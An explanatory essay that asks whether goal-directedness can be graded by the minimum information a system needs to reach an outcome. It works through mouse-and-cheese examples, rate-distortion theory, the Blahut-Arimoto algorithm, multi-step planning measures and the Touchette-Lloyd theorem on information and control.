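# Can Minimal Information Requirements Grade How Goal-Directed a System Is?

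## What is the proposal to grade goal-directedness in bits?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system organises its behaviour around bringing about some outcome. Biologists, philosophers and engineers all use the idea, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call it a key aspect of agency and a critical element in many worries about harm from artificial intelligence. Most people think it comes in degrees, so that a mouse has more of it than a thermostat and a rock has none, but there is no agreed way to measure it numerically. A system can bring about some outcomes only if it finds out something about its surroundings, and one proposal grades the system by the smallest number of bits it must find out.

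The intuition comes from comparing a rock that is still in the same field a year later, a ball that rolls down the side of a bowl and comes to rest at the bottom, a thermostat that brings a room to 20 degrees, and a mouse that reaches the cheese. These are hard to tell apart by their final states alone. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that a goal can be ascribed wherever many starting states lead to a few final ones. The ball meets this criterion because it reaches the bottom from every side.

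The four differ in how much information each needs along the way. The rock and the ball need none; gravity and the slope carry the ball to its end point wherever it starts. The thermostat must register whether the room is too cold, which is a single yes or no. The mouse must learn where the cheese is, which takes more information the more places the cheese could be.

Thermostats are hard to classify. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, report that some accounts count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent, though most people would not. Their own scheme sorts systems into three classes, by whether a system has memory and whether its rules change with experience. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in the lowest class but list "bang-bang" thermostats among the examples one class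 up, although "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off switching.

### The mouse and the boxes

Suppose someone hides a piece of cheese in one of two boxes, or one of eight in another version, with each box equally likely. A mouse may open only one box, because with unlimited tries it would get the cheese without any clue. Salge and Polani (2014), in *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information*, simulated an agent that hunts for treasure in ten locations and remembers which ones it has found empty. With no advance hint, it needed about 5.5 turns on average.

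The mouse is the agent, meaning only the thing that acts. The environment is everything outside the mouse that affects the outcome. Its state is which box holds the cheese, so the larger version has eight possible states. An action is opening one box. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the action in each state the agent can sense. "Always open box 1" and "open each box with probability 1/8" are both policies. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how well it meets the goal. Here the cheese counts as 1 and an empty box as 0, so the average utility equals the success rate. A mouse that picks blindly among eight boxes scores 1/8.

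Two quantities from Claude Shannon's theory of communication do the rest of the work. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The position of the cheese has an entropy of 1 bit with two boxes and 3 bits with eight, since three yes-or-no questions can identify one box out of eight. If the cheese always went into the same box, the entropy would be 0. If it went into the left of two boxes three times out of four, the entropy would be about 0.81 bits.

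Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

Here S is the state, A is the action, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows the action. Suppose the eight-box mouse always opens the right box. An onlooker who sees which box it opens then knows where the cheese was, so the mutual information is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. If the mouse can smell only which half of the row the cheese is in, and picks at random within that half, the onlooker has four candidates left and the mutual information is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the mutual information is 0.

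### Available, used and required

"The information a mouse needs" can mean several things, and the proposal concerns only one of them. Suppose the eight-box room also has a lamp with sixteen equally likely brightness levels, which are unrelated to the cheese. The mouse can see the lamp and smell the cheese. The state of the room now has an entropy of 3 + 4 = 7 bits. Three mice with the same senses behave as follows.

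| Mouse | Available to the senses | Information used | Success rate | Required for that success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the box that smells of cheese | 7 bits | 3 bits | 100% | 3 bits |
| Lets the lamp decide (two levels per box) | 7 bits | 3 bits | 12.5% | 0 bits |
| Always opens the box by the door | 7 bits | 0 bits | 12.5% | 0 bits |

Information available to the senses is what a system could in principle pick up. It is a poor guide to behaviour, and a sensor often delivers more than the system can use. According to *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (2014), even a minimal sensor can carry additional information along with the relevant part. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, set available information aside by assuming that the agent could see the full state of the world, as do Salge and Polani.

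Information used is the mutual information between states and actions under the policy the system actually follows. In the treasure hunt, looking at one random location gives about 0.468 bits of information about where the treasure is, while a single move by an agent that is still searching carries only about 0.042 bits. A system can use a lot of information to no purpose, like the mouse that obeys the lamp.

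Required information is the minimum mutual information between states and actions that a policy needs to reach a given level of success. It can be less than the information a system uses, even when the system always succeeds. Suppose that on half of all days there is cheese in the left box only, and on the other half in both boxes. A mouse that always opens the left box always finds cheese and uses no information. A second mouse opens the left box on the left-only days and picks at random on the others. It also always finds cheese, but it uses about 0.31 bits because its behaviour varies with the kind of day. Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues (2006) describe this case in abstract form in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, and for this reason they define the quantity as the minimum over all policies that reach the given level of success. They call it "relevant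 information".

Using the minimum keeps the proposal from rewarding a system merely for exchanging many bits with its surroundings. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) contains a related warning about directed information, which flows from an agent's actions to later events. It describes maximising that flow and pursuing a goal as "opposite activities", because maximising it calls for randomised actions, while an agent pursuing a goal tends to settle on the best one.

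### The proposal, and who has made it

The proposal grades how goal-directed a system is by the required information for the outcome it brings about, at its rate of success. The more bits the outcome requires at that rate, the more goal-directed the system is.

Two limiting cases from Polani and colleagues set the ends of the scale. If one action is best in every state, the required information is zero, because the system can take that action without observing the state. If each state has a different best action, the required information equals the full entropy of the state. The rock and the ball therefore score 0, at least on the everyday description in which neither has any actions to choose between. A thermostat in a room that is too cold half the time scores 1 bit, as does the two-box mouse, and the eight-box mouse scores 3 bits. Under the proposal, then, the thermostat and the two-box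 mouse are equally goal-directed, which not everyone will accept.

Polani, Martinetz and Kim (2001) introduced the quantity in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for the Quantification of Relevance* to measure the information relevant to a decision-maker, not to grade anything, and discussed its use in studying how sensors evolve. Tishby and Polani describe relevant information as the "minimal informational cost" of reaching a given level of reward. In *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, van Dijk and Polani (2011) use the sensory information an agent processes as a measure of its "cognitive burden" and look for ways to reduce it. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, work in a tradition that subtracts a penalty for information processing from utility. The traveller that uses the least information in their paper picks a compass bearing and keeps to it without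 taking in anything more about where it is, which engineers call open-loop control. In all of this work, an agent that gets the same result with fewer bits is better off. Treating a high bit requirement as a sign of strong goal-directedness is a further step that needs its own argument.

No one appears to have proposed in print that goal-directedness be graded by required information as such. The closest proposal is in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), which suggests that the more semantic information a physical system has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent. Semantic information is the part of a system's information about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. The paper identifies it through thought experiments that scramble the link between system and environment.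 Rocks swapped between fields have crumbled no more a year later than if they had been left in place. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean are doing about as well an hour later. Food-caching birds put into random forests cannot find their stores and are more likely to die. These examples show how much each system's survival depends on the information. The amount of semantic information is measured separately, as the fewest bits that can survive the scrambling with no loss of viability.

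One of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's illustrations is nearly the same as the two-box mouse. Food is in location A or B with equal probability, and a system that loses its information about which one finds the food only half the time. But their suggestion differs from the proposal in important ways. It grades autonomous agency and allows only one goal, self-maintenance, because they hold that goals assigned from outside have meaning only for the scientist who assigns them. It also starts with the information a particular system has and removes the part that isn't useful, whereas required information is a minimum over every policy that would achieve the goal. They offer it as a possible definition and leave open which of their several measures would best identify agents.

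Other graded schemes use measures other than required information. Kagan and colleagues rank kinds of information processing and claim only a necessary condition for agency. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) has a six-level scale of goal complexity, which could be measured in bits as the length of the shortest description of the goal. Going from two boxes to eight triples the information the mouse needs but barely changes this length, because "open the box with the cheese" describes the goal in both cases.

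### What a grade should do

A number earns the name of a grade of goal-directedness only if it behaves like one. Four demands seem reasonable.

1. It gives zero to systems that have no goal. The rock should score nothing, and so should a mouse that opens boxes blindly.
2. It puts the clear cases in the right order. The rock belongs below the mouse, and a measure that reversed them would be measuring something else. Clumsy pursuit should count for something too: *Measuring Goal-Directedness* covers every level of competence, so as not to assume that only optimal agents are goal-directed.
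3. It allows comparison between systems of different kinds. Here bits start with an advantage. Polani and colleagues point out that utility comes in units peculiar to each problem, while information always comes in bits, and for Tishby and Polani this common language is a main attraction of the approach. A shared unit does not guarantee a fair comparison, though. The thermostat's bit is a bit per reading and the mouse's 3 bits are for a single trial, and a thermostat takes many readings in a day.
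4. It does not turn on arbitrary choices by whoever does the measuring.

The last demand is the most disputed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any figure reflects how well a formal model fits the system. One difficulty it raises is how to distinguish a system directed at one goal from a system directed at a more specific version of that goal, such as a mouse that seeks the cheese from a mouse that seeks the cheese in the quietest box. Samengo reaches a similar conclusion from physics. A demon that lets gas molecules through a door in only one direction will gather them all in one chamber, so the gas alone seems to pursue a goal. That appearance vanishes once the observer counts the demon and its memory as part of the system.

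Kagan and colleagues resist this line of thought because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. A middle position is also possible. Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that their measure depends on "subjective" choices of the boundary between system and environment, the timescale and the starting probabilities. They suggest choosing the boundaries, timescales and starting conditions that maximize the measure. A grade's dependence on such choices is less of a problem when there is a principled way to make them.

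## How is the smallest sufficient number of bits calculated?

To calculate required information, one searches through policies. Write p(s) for the probability of each state, p(a|s) for the probability that a policy picks action a in state s, and U(s,a) for the utility of taking that action in that state. The required information for an average utility of at least u is then

I_req(u) = min I(S;A), over all policies p(a|s) with Σ p(s) p(a|s) U(s,a) ≥ u

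Salge and Polani state the definition in this form.

Policies with the same imperfect success rate can also differ in their mutual information. In the two-box room with a target of 80% success, one mouse might open the correct box 80% of the time, wherever the cheese is. Another might always succeed when the cheese is on the left and succeed only 60% of the time when it is on the right. Both find the cheese on 80% of days, but the first uses 0.278 bits and the second 0.396. The second mouse's perfect record on the left adds more bits than its poorer record on the right removes.

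### The likeness to compressing a signal

Claude Shannon posed the same mathematical problem for communication in his rate-distortion theory, which finds the fewest bits that describe a signal to a given accuracy, as when someone shrinks a photograph and accepts some blur. The sender chooses a rule that turns each original symbol x into a reproduction y, and a distortion function measures the harm done by reproducing x as y. The theory finds the smallest I(X;Y) that keeps the average distortion under a limit. Replacing the original with the state, the reproduction with the action and the distortion with negative utility gives the definition above.

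The cost function determines which differences between signals need bits. *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* gives the example of copying one of three equally likely symbols. A perfect copy takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If mistakes on the third symbol do no harm, 0.67 bits are enough. The same holds for a mouse looking for cheese in one of three boxes if the cheese in the third is always mouldy, because when the cheese is there, it does not matter which box the mouse opens.

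Rate-distortion theory also shows that, for fixed state probabilities, mutual information is a convex function of the policy, as Tishby and Polani point out. The function's graph is bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where a search could get stuck. There is therefore a single smallest number of bits, although several policies may reach it.

### The form of the best policy

A Lagrange multiplier turns a search under a constraint into a search without one, by putting a price on the constraint. The price here, β, is the number of units of information that a unit of utility is worth. The quantity to minimise becomes

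I(S;A) − β E[U] = Σ p(s) p(a|s) [ln (p(a|s)/p(a)) − βU(s,a)]

where E[U] is the average utility and p(a) = Σ p(s) p(a|s) is how often the policy takes action a overall. Natural logarithms keep the algebra short, and dividing the information by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives bits.

Now change one entry p(a|s) by a tiny amount. At the minimum such a change brings no gain, apart from what it takes to keep the probabilities in each state adding up to 1. A second multiplier λ(s), one for each state, takes care of that. The derivative of the logarithm leaves a constant behind, which the accompanying change in p(a) cancels, so the condition is

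p(s) [ln (p(a|s)/p(a)) − βU(s,a)] = λ(s)

Dividing by p(s), taking exponentials and collecting the terms that do not depend on the action into one factor gives

p(a|s) = p(a) exp(βU(s,a)) / Z(s)

Dividing by Z(s), the sum of the numerators over all actions, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy starts from p(a), the system's overall probability of taking each action, and shifts probability towards the actions that do better in the current state. When β is close to zero, the shift is small and the policy is almost the same in every state. When β is very large, nearly all the probability goes to the best actions in each state.

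This formula does not yet determine the policy, because p(a) on the right-hand side depends on p(a|s) on the left. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto discovered independently, solves this problem by iteration. It starts with any guess at the policy, computes the overall action probabilities p(a) from it, computes a new policy from p(a) with the formula, and repeats the last two steps.

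Suppose the two-box mouse starts with a habit of opening the left box 90% of the time, and β is ln 4, about 1.39. The formula then makes it open the left box 97% of the time when the cheese is on the left and 69% of the time when it is on the right, which averages to 83%. Using 83% as the new habit gives an average of 75%, and further rounds give 68%, then 62%, eventually settling at 50%. By then the mouse opens the correct box four times in five. With fixed utilities and state probabilities, the procedure always converges on the minimum, provided the first guess gives every action a nonzero probability, since an action that starts at zero stays at zero.

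Running the algorithm for one value of β gives one point, which pairs a level of utility with the fewest bits needed to reach it. Running it for every value traces a curve, with utility on the horizontal axis and bits on the vertical axis. The curve stays at zero up to the highest utility a system can get by acting blindly, then climbs more and more steeply. Every possible policy falls on or above the curve. The slope at any point is β, the number of extra bits needed per unit of extra utility at that point.

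### Two boxes and eight

The cheese example doesn't need the algorithm, because the boxes are interchangeable, so the best policy opens each of the n boxes equally often overall. The formula then gives the chance of opening the correct box as e^β / (e^β + n − 1). An 80% success rate requires e^β = 4 with two boxes and e^β = 28 with eight.

The bits follow from what an onlooker can infer. Someone who sees the mouse open a box, and knows that it succeeds with probability u, gives that box probability u and shares the rest equally among the other n − 1. The onlooker's remaining uncertainty is h(u) + (1 − u) log₂(n − 1), where h(u) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability u. Subtracting it from the initial uncertainty gives

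I_req(u) = log₂ n − h(u) − (1 − u) log₂(n − 1)

for any success rate from 1/n upwards. At 80%, h(u) is 0.722. Two boxes therefore require 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, since the last term vanishes, and eight boxes require 3 − 0.722 − 0.2 × 2.807 = 1.72 bits.

| Success rate | Two boxes | Eight boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 1.72 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 2.25 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 2.89 |
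| 100% | 1 | 3 |

A mouse that succeeds half the time with eight boxes needs more bits than one that succeeds 90% of the time with two. In both rooms, equal increases in the success rate take more bits as the rate nears 100%. In the two-box room, going from 80% to 100% takes more than twice as many bits as reaching 80%.

The formula matches a simulation of a ten-location treasure hunt by Salge and Polani. A lone searcher got 18% of its moves right, with each move carrying 0.042 bits. An agent that could also watch nine others search got 30% right, at 0.220 bits per move. The formula gives 0.042 and 0.22 bits for those success rates. This agreement makes sense because the searchers have no reason to prefer one empty location to another, so they spread their mistakes evenly, as the best policy does.

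A mouse that only has to choose the correct box 80% of the time needs 0.278 bits, less than the one bit a yes-or-no answer carries. A weak sense of smell that points to the correct box 80% of the time provides exactly that amount. Another mouse might reach the same success rate by checking where the cheese is on a random 60% of days and guessing on the others. It takes in 0.6 bits a day on average, but its choices still share only 0.278 bits with the position of the cheese. Required information is thus the minimum a system must take in, though a system may not always be able to reach that minimum. Tishby and Polani note that results in coding theory typically hold only in the limit of long sequences, and they suggest interpreting the figures as averages over endlessly repeated runs or over many decisions that share one pool of processing capacity.

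### Tasks with many steps

Opening a box is a single decision, but a mouse in a maze makes many, and each move affects where it will be when it makes the next. The standard model of this is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action (the dynamics), and a reward for each step. The utility of an action is now the immediate reward plus the total reward expected afterwards if the system follows its policy.

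That makes utility depend on the policy, so the algorithm needs a third step that recalculates the utilities in each round. The algorithm is then no longer guaranteed to converge. *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (2013) reports good convergence in practice but no known proof. It applies the method to an agent that moves north, east, south or west on a grid of 7 by 14 cells. Reaching a corner as fast as possible takes 0.35 bits per step, and reaching a cell in the middle takes 1.19. An agent with no information can still move north and west at random until the walls stop it in the corner. Its average utility is then 0.67, compared with 0.13 when the goal is in the middle.

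The probabilities of the states also depend on the policy, because a mouse that never enters a corridor never has to find its way along it. The original method of Polani and colleagues ignores this and treats every state as equally likely, which can distort the result.

The same 2013 work shows the weakness with a small example, retold here with a mouse. The mouse comes to a fork where both corridors are equally long and lead to the cheese. The left corridor has four junctions where the mouse must turn right, left, right, left. The right corridor also has four junctions, but either turn will do at each. A mouse that always turns right gets the cheese as fast as possible without using any information. The step-by-step method instead arrives at a mouse that tosses a coin at the fork. Half its runs go down the left corridor, where each of the four junctions requires 1 bit, and the average over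 all steps is 1/3 of a bit.

The method goes wrong because both turns are equally good at the fork, so choosing at random there carries no immediate penalty. The penalty comes later, in states whose probabilities the method treats as fixed. Recalculating those probabilities in each round does not fully solve the problem. That version keeps the always-right policy if it starts with it, but does not reach it from a random start.

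Van Dijk and Polani introduced look-ahead relevant information to deal with the problem. They give each state an information cost that includes the expected cost of what follows, just as utility includes future reward:

J(s) = D(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s) J(s′)

D(s) is the information used to choose an action in state s, s′ is the next state, and γ is the probability that the task continues for another step. The 2011 paper defines D(s) as the amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the action. This can be negative for some states, just as news of track repairs makes a normally punctual train harder to predict. A later state would then seem to cancel bits already used. The 2013 version therefore uses D(s) = Σ p(a|s) log₂(p(a|s)/p(a)), which has the same average but is never negative.

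The solution keeps its form, with the later information cost set against utility:

p(a|s) ∝ p(a) exp(βU(s,a) − expected later cost)

The cost is in natural units, as in the derivation above. For the mouse at the fork, the left corridor has a later cost of 4 bits under the coin-tossing policy and the right corridor has none. Each bit halves the odds of turning left, so if γ is close to 1, they fall from even to about 1 to 16 in one round. With further rounds, the mouse comes to turn right every time.

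Van Dijk and Polani tested the idea on an agent that crosses a river on a grid of 40 by 17 cells. The agent can jump north-east, east or south-east. One strip of land leads all the way across, a second ends in a line of water, and two paths of lily pads lie between them. Half of all jumps from a lily pad land one cell off course, and landing in the water is penalized ten times as heavily as an ordinary jump. The best crossings use the unbroken strip or the lily pads. Only one jump is right in each cell on the pads, while on land several are.

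The original method, which treats all cells as equally likely, gave a requirement of 0.86 bits per jump for the best crossing. When the calculation is redone for the cells that the agent actually visits, the same policy uses 1.07 bits. Updating the probabilities in every round reduced this to 1.04 bits, and looking ahead reduced it to 0.78 bits at the same level of performance. The look-ahead agent takes the strip of land whenever it can. It uses more information than the others in the first few columns, where it steers towards the strip, and less later.

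Van Dijk and Polani call their method a heuristic. At very low levels of information it does slightly worse than the step-by-step version, and they conclude that neither method always finds the true minimum. So for tasks of many steps, a published figure is best read as an upper limit on the required information, because a known policy manages with that many bits but another may need fewer.

### Information-to-go

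Tishby and Polani count bits over the whole future in a different way. Their information-to-go compares the probability of each future sequence of states and actions, given the present state and action, with the probability it would have if every later state and action came independently from fixed background frequencies. The average logarithm of that ratio is the number of bits needed to specify what will happen. Like utility, it builds up step by step, and each step adds two terms:

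log₂ (p(s′|s,a)/p̂(s′)) + log₂ (π(a′|s′)/π̂(a′))

Here π is the policy and the hats mark the background frequencies. The first term, the environment's response, measures how far the move narrows down the next state. The second is the complexity of the agent's next decision. Tishby and Polani minimise the sum of all these terms minus β times the expected reward, with an algorithm that combines Blahut and Arimoto's steps with the usual recalculation of utility. In their test, an agent crosses a maze and loses a point for every step. With little information it wanders almost at random and arrives late, and its route gets shorter as it is allowed more information. They too leave the proof of convergence for later.

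Information-to-go covers both the agent and its environment, so it is generally larger than the amount of information the agent has to process. For example, if an agent moves reliably from cell to cell on a 25-cell grid, and the background frequencies make all cells equally likely, every move adds log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits, through the first term, even if the agent ignores where it is. Information-to-go also leaves out the first action, so it would count no decisions for a mouse that opens just one box.

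Archer and colleagues remove both features in their measure, Decision Information. It keeps only the decision term, includes the first decision, and takes the background frequencies from the cells where the agent is likely to be before it reaches the goal. On a five-by-five grid, going from a corner to the centre takes 5.42 bits and going from the centre to the corner takes 1.42, although both journeys are four moves long. These totals for whole journeys are not directly comparable with van Dijk and Polani's figures, which are averages per jump.

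The result also depends on the background frequencies chosen for the actions. Archer and colleagues discuss an earlier measure that assumes all actions are equally likely beforehand. If the goal always lies to the north or east, an agent that picks one of those two directions at random in every cell uses no information about its position, yet this measure assigns it 1 bit per move. Required information instead compares the agent's behaviour in each cell with its own average behaviour, p(a), and so gives zero bits.

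### What has to be settled first

Each of these calculations requires specifying the states and their probabilities, the available actions, the dynamics, the utility function and the level of success. In the box task, changing any of them changes the number of bits needed. The table gives the bits needed for an average utility of 0.8 and for the best possible result. An average utility of 0.8 means 80% success in every row except the one with the shock.

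| Version of the task | Ingredient changed | Average utility of 0.8 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes, equally likely | none | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| Cheese on the left three days out of four | state probabilities | 0.09 bits | 0.81 bits |
| The chosen lid sticks one time in ten | dynamics | 0.50 bits | 1 bit |
| A wrong choice brings a shock worth −1 | utility | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Eight boxes | states and actions | 1.72 bits | 3 bits |
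| Eight boxes, four levers that each open two | states and actions | 0.96 bits | 2 bits |

The sticking lid raises the requirement because the mouse must now choose correctly on 89% of days to eat on 80% of them. The shock raises it too, because an average of 0.8 now takes 90% success.

The state probabilities are often the hardest input to justify. A uniform distribution suits an agent that knows nothing about where it is likely to be, which is how *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* interprets it. Archer and colleagues object that it gives cells the agent hardly ever visits the same weight as those it visits often near the goal. In the box task, whoever hides the cheese sets the frequencies, and one can count them. For an animal in a forest, someone has to decide which situations to include and how often each occurs, and the required information depends on those decisions.

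## Why might needing more information indicate a more goal-directed system?

A system must adjust its responses to keep an outcome steady as circumstances change. A system that needs many bits of information to do this is keeping the outcome steady across many different circumstances, which is a large part of what people mean by pursuing a goal. This is the best argument for counting a high bit requirement as a sign of strong goal-directedness, although the researchers who first calculated such requirements treated them as a burden. The argument rests on results from physics and from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

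### Variety against variety

These results concern actions that alter the state of the world, so the eight-box example needs a small change. The boxes now sit in a ring on a turntable, with the cheese equally likely to be in any of them. Instead of walking to a box, the mouse turns the table by zero to seven places and eats if the cheese stops at the only hatch. Choosing how far to turn takes the same 3 bits as choosing a box did.

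Suppose a stiff catch lets the table turn only by 0, 2, 4 or 6 places. Even if the mouse can smell exactly where the cheese is, it can at best bring the cheese to either the hatch or the place beside it. If the table could turn by only one fixed amount, the cheese could end up in any of the eight places. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, called the general rule the law of requisite variety, where variety is the number of distinct possibilities. The law applies when any one response sends different disturbances to different outcomes, as each turn of the table does. The number of outcomes then cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. In bits, the division becomes a subtraction, so 3 bits of disturbance minus 2 bits of response leaves at least 1 bit of variety in the outcome.

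Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connected the law of requisite variety with a theorem of Shannon's about how much noise a correction channel, a side line carrying extra information, can remove from a message. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* accordingly interprets the law to mean that the information available limits how much appropriate selection a regulator can perform.

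A large repertoire is no use unless the responses fit the disturbances. A mouse that picks among all eight turns at random has as much variety as the table allows, and it eats one day in eight. Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, tied regulation to "transinformation", an older word for mutual information, between a regulator and its "opponent", the system it has to counteract. For the turntable, a bound of this kind takes only a few steps to derive. Write S for where the cheese starts, S′ for where it ends up and A for the turn. An onlooker who sees the turn still has H(S|A) bits of uncertainty about the starting place. The turn moved every place by the same amount, so the onlooker is exactly as uncertain about the final place. Someone who did not see the turn cannot be less uncertain on average, and therefore

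H(S′) ≥ H(S|A) = H(S) − I(S;A)

To remove all 3 bits of uncertainty about where the cheese ends up, the mouse's turns must share 3 bits with where it started.

Conant also distinguished two types of regulator. An error-controlled regulator, such as a thermostat, reacts to a deviation that has already begun. A cause-controlled regulator reacts to the disturbance itself, as the mouse does when it smells the cheese before turning the table. He showed that error-controlled regulators are essentially coding devices that exploit constraints in the sequence of inputs. A thermostat, for example, can rely on its last reading because rooms warm and cool slowly. Conant's work suggested that regulating a system might require modelling it, a question he and Ashby took up in 1970.

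### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

A turn of the table keeps the eight starting places apart. Pulling out a bath plug does the opposite, since the water ends up in the drain wherever in the bath it was. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, found a bound that covers both kinds of action. They compared closed-loop control, in which the action depends on information about the state, with open-loop control, in which it does not. An open-loop controller follows what is often called a blind policy. If ΔH is the amount by which the entropy of the state falls, the theorem is

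ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(S;A)

Here ΔH_open^max is the largest entropy reduction any blind policy could achieve with the same actions. Each bit of information the controller gathers can therefore reduce entropy by at most one bit beyond this maximum.

The proof in Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, goes as follows.

1. Take only the occasions on which the controller chose one particular action, a. On those occasions the state has the distribution p(s|a), which is usually narrower than the overall distribution p(s).
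2. On those occasions the controller does just what a blind controller would do if it always took action a and faced p(s|a). The entropy can therefore fall by at most the blind maximum: H(S′|a) ≥ H(S|a) − ΔH_open^max.
3. Averaging over the actions gives H(S′|A) ≥ H(S|A) − ΔH_open^max.
4. Someone who does not know the action is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so H(S′) ≥ H(S′|A).
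5. Hence H(S) − H(S′) ≤ H(S) − H(S|A) + ΔH_open^max, and the first two terms on the right are I(S;A).

The blind maximum has to be taken over every possible starting distribution, because p(s|a) in the second step may be very different from p(s). Suppose the cheese starts in one of two known boxes on the turntable, and any wrong turn throws it at random into one of the seven places away from the hatch. A mouse with a nose uses 1 bit of information and always eats, so the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0. A blind mouse misses half the time, so the entropy rises from 1 bit to 2.4. The two final entropies differ by 2.4 bits, although the first mouse used only 1 bit of information. This is consistent with the theorem, because the best a blind mouse can do over all starting distributions is leave the entropy unchanged, for instance when it knows beforehand where the cheese is.

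### Eight boxes, with and without a funnel

On the ordinary turntable, every turn only rearranges the places, so a blind policy cannot reduce the entropy and ΔH_open^max is 0. Any reduction a mouse achieves must therefore come from information. The table gives the theorem's lower limit on the bits used by each of six mice, all starting from 3 bits of uncertainty.

| Mouse | Success rate | Entropy left | Least information used |
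|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns the cheese to the hatch | 100% | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Right four times in five, misses spread evenly | 80% | 1.28 bits | 1.72 bits |
| Right four times in five, misses always one place short | 80% | 0.72 bits | 2.28 bits |
| Smells only which half of the ring, turns by 0 or 4 | 25% | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Always turns by two places | 12.5% | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Always parks the cheese opposite the hatch | 0% | 0 bits | 3 bits |

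In each case the mouse uses exactly the minimum information. The second row also matches the 1.72 bits required for 80% success with eight boxes.

If the turntable is replaced with a shallow bowl that has a hole in the middle, the cheese slides into the hole from any of the eight places, whatever the mouse does. The entropy falls from 3 bits to 0, as it does with the best mouse on the turntable. But a blind policy does equally well, so ΔH_open^max is 3 bits and the lower limit on information is 3 − 3 = 0. Even if a mouse on the rim is smelling the cheese and chasing it, using all 3 bits, the outcome gives no evidence of this.

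The result is the same if the bowl is flat until the mouse pulls a lever that tips it. A mouse that always pulls the lever gathers the cheese into one place without information, because that action alone funnels the cheese. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a tutorial on the theorem, makes a similar comparison between earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones. It treats earplugs as a blind policy because they dampen sound without detecting it, whereas the headphones detect the incoming sound and produce its inverse.

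### What an observer can conclude

Rearranged, the theorem becomes a test:

I(S;A) ≥ ΔH − ΔH_open^max

If outcomes narrow more than any blind policy could make them, the system must have used information, and the excess is a lower limit on how much. An observer who knows what the available actions do can work this out from the outcomes alone. Because the inequality holds for every policy, the excess is also a lower limit on the required information when success means narrowing outcomes.

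The proposal needs this inference to tell the mouse from the ball in the bowl. Samengo's criterion, that many starting states lead to few final ones, fits both. Subtracting what a blind policy could do leaves the ball with zero bits, since the slope alone brings it to the bottom, and leaves the turntable mouse with its 3 bits. The same reasoning applies to the demon that gathers gas molecules on one side of a wall. *Do-Divergence* derives a related bound, under which a demon that lowers the molecules' entropy by n bits through sorting must take actions that share at least n bits of information with its observations.

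But the lower limit can be far below the true figure. In a game from the tutorial, a computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random and a player enters a string. The output is 00000 if the two match and the computer's string otherwise. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. Without seeing any of the computer's digits, the player can reduce the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94 at best. Seeing the first digit lowers this to 4.85, seeing two lowers it to 4.63, and seeing all five lowers it to 0.

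A player who sees four digits and guesses the fifth leaves 2.83 bits of entropy, a reduction of 2.17. A blind player can remove at most 1 bit, by entering 11111 when the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the four-digit player used at least 1.17 bits, though the player actually used 4. Seeing the fifth digit removes the remaining 2.83 bits, so "one bit for one bit" holds for the totals but not for each additional bit.

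### Why the requirement might work as a scale

So far the argument shows that some achievements are impossible without information. The proposal also depends on the claim that a system is more goal-directed the more information its achievement requires.

A system that needs more information may be more goal-directed because it has to distinguish more situations and respond correctly to each. A mouse that needs 3 bits must act correctly in eight equally likely situations, each calling for a different action, while a thermostat that needs 1 bit must do so in two. A fixed habit would work in only one of these situations, and acting at random would work in each only some of the time. As the requirement grows, the surroundings can account for less of the result, and more of it must come from the system adjusting its actions to reach the same end. People attribute goals to animals for much the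 same reason, when they see one reach the same food by whichever route is open.

This argument is plausible, but the Touchette-Lloyd theorem supports only part of it. The theorem measures how much a system narrows the outcomes, regardless of which outcomes it narrows them to. The mouse that always parks the cheese opposite the hatch reduces the entropy by 3 bits, the same as the mouse that always eats. The two mice that succeed 80% of the time differ by more than half a bit only because one misses more predictably, which doesn't get it any more cheese. Touchette and Lloyd say in their 2000 paper that control "requires more than limiting its entropy", though they regard the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite. In 2004 they added that some applications call for other criteria, such as closeness to a target distribution, or even for raising the entropy. Someone stirring sugar into tea,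 for instance, wants to spread the sugar out.

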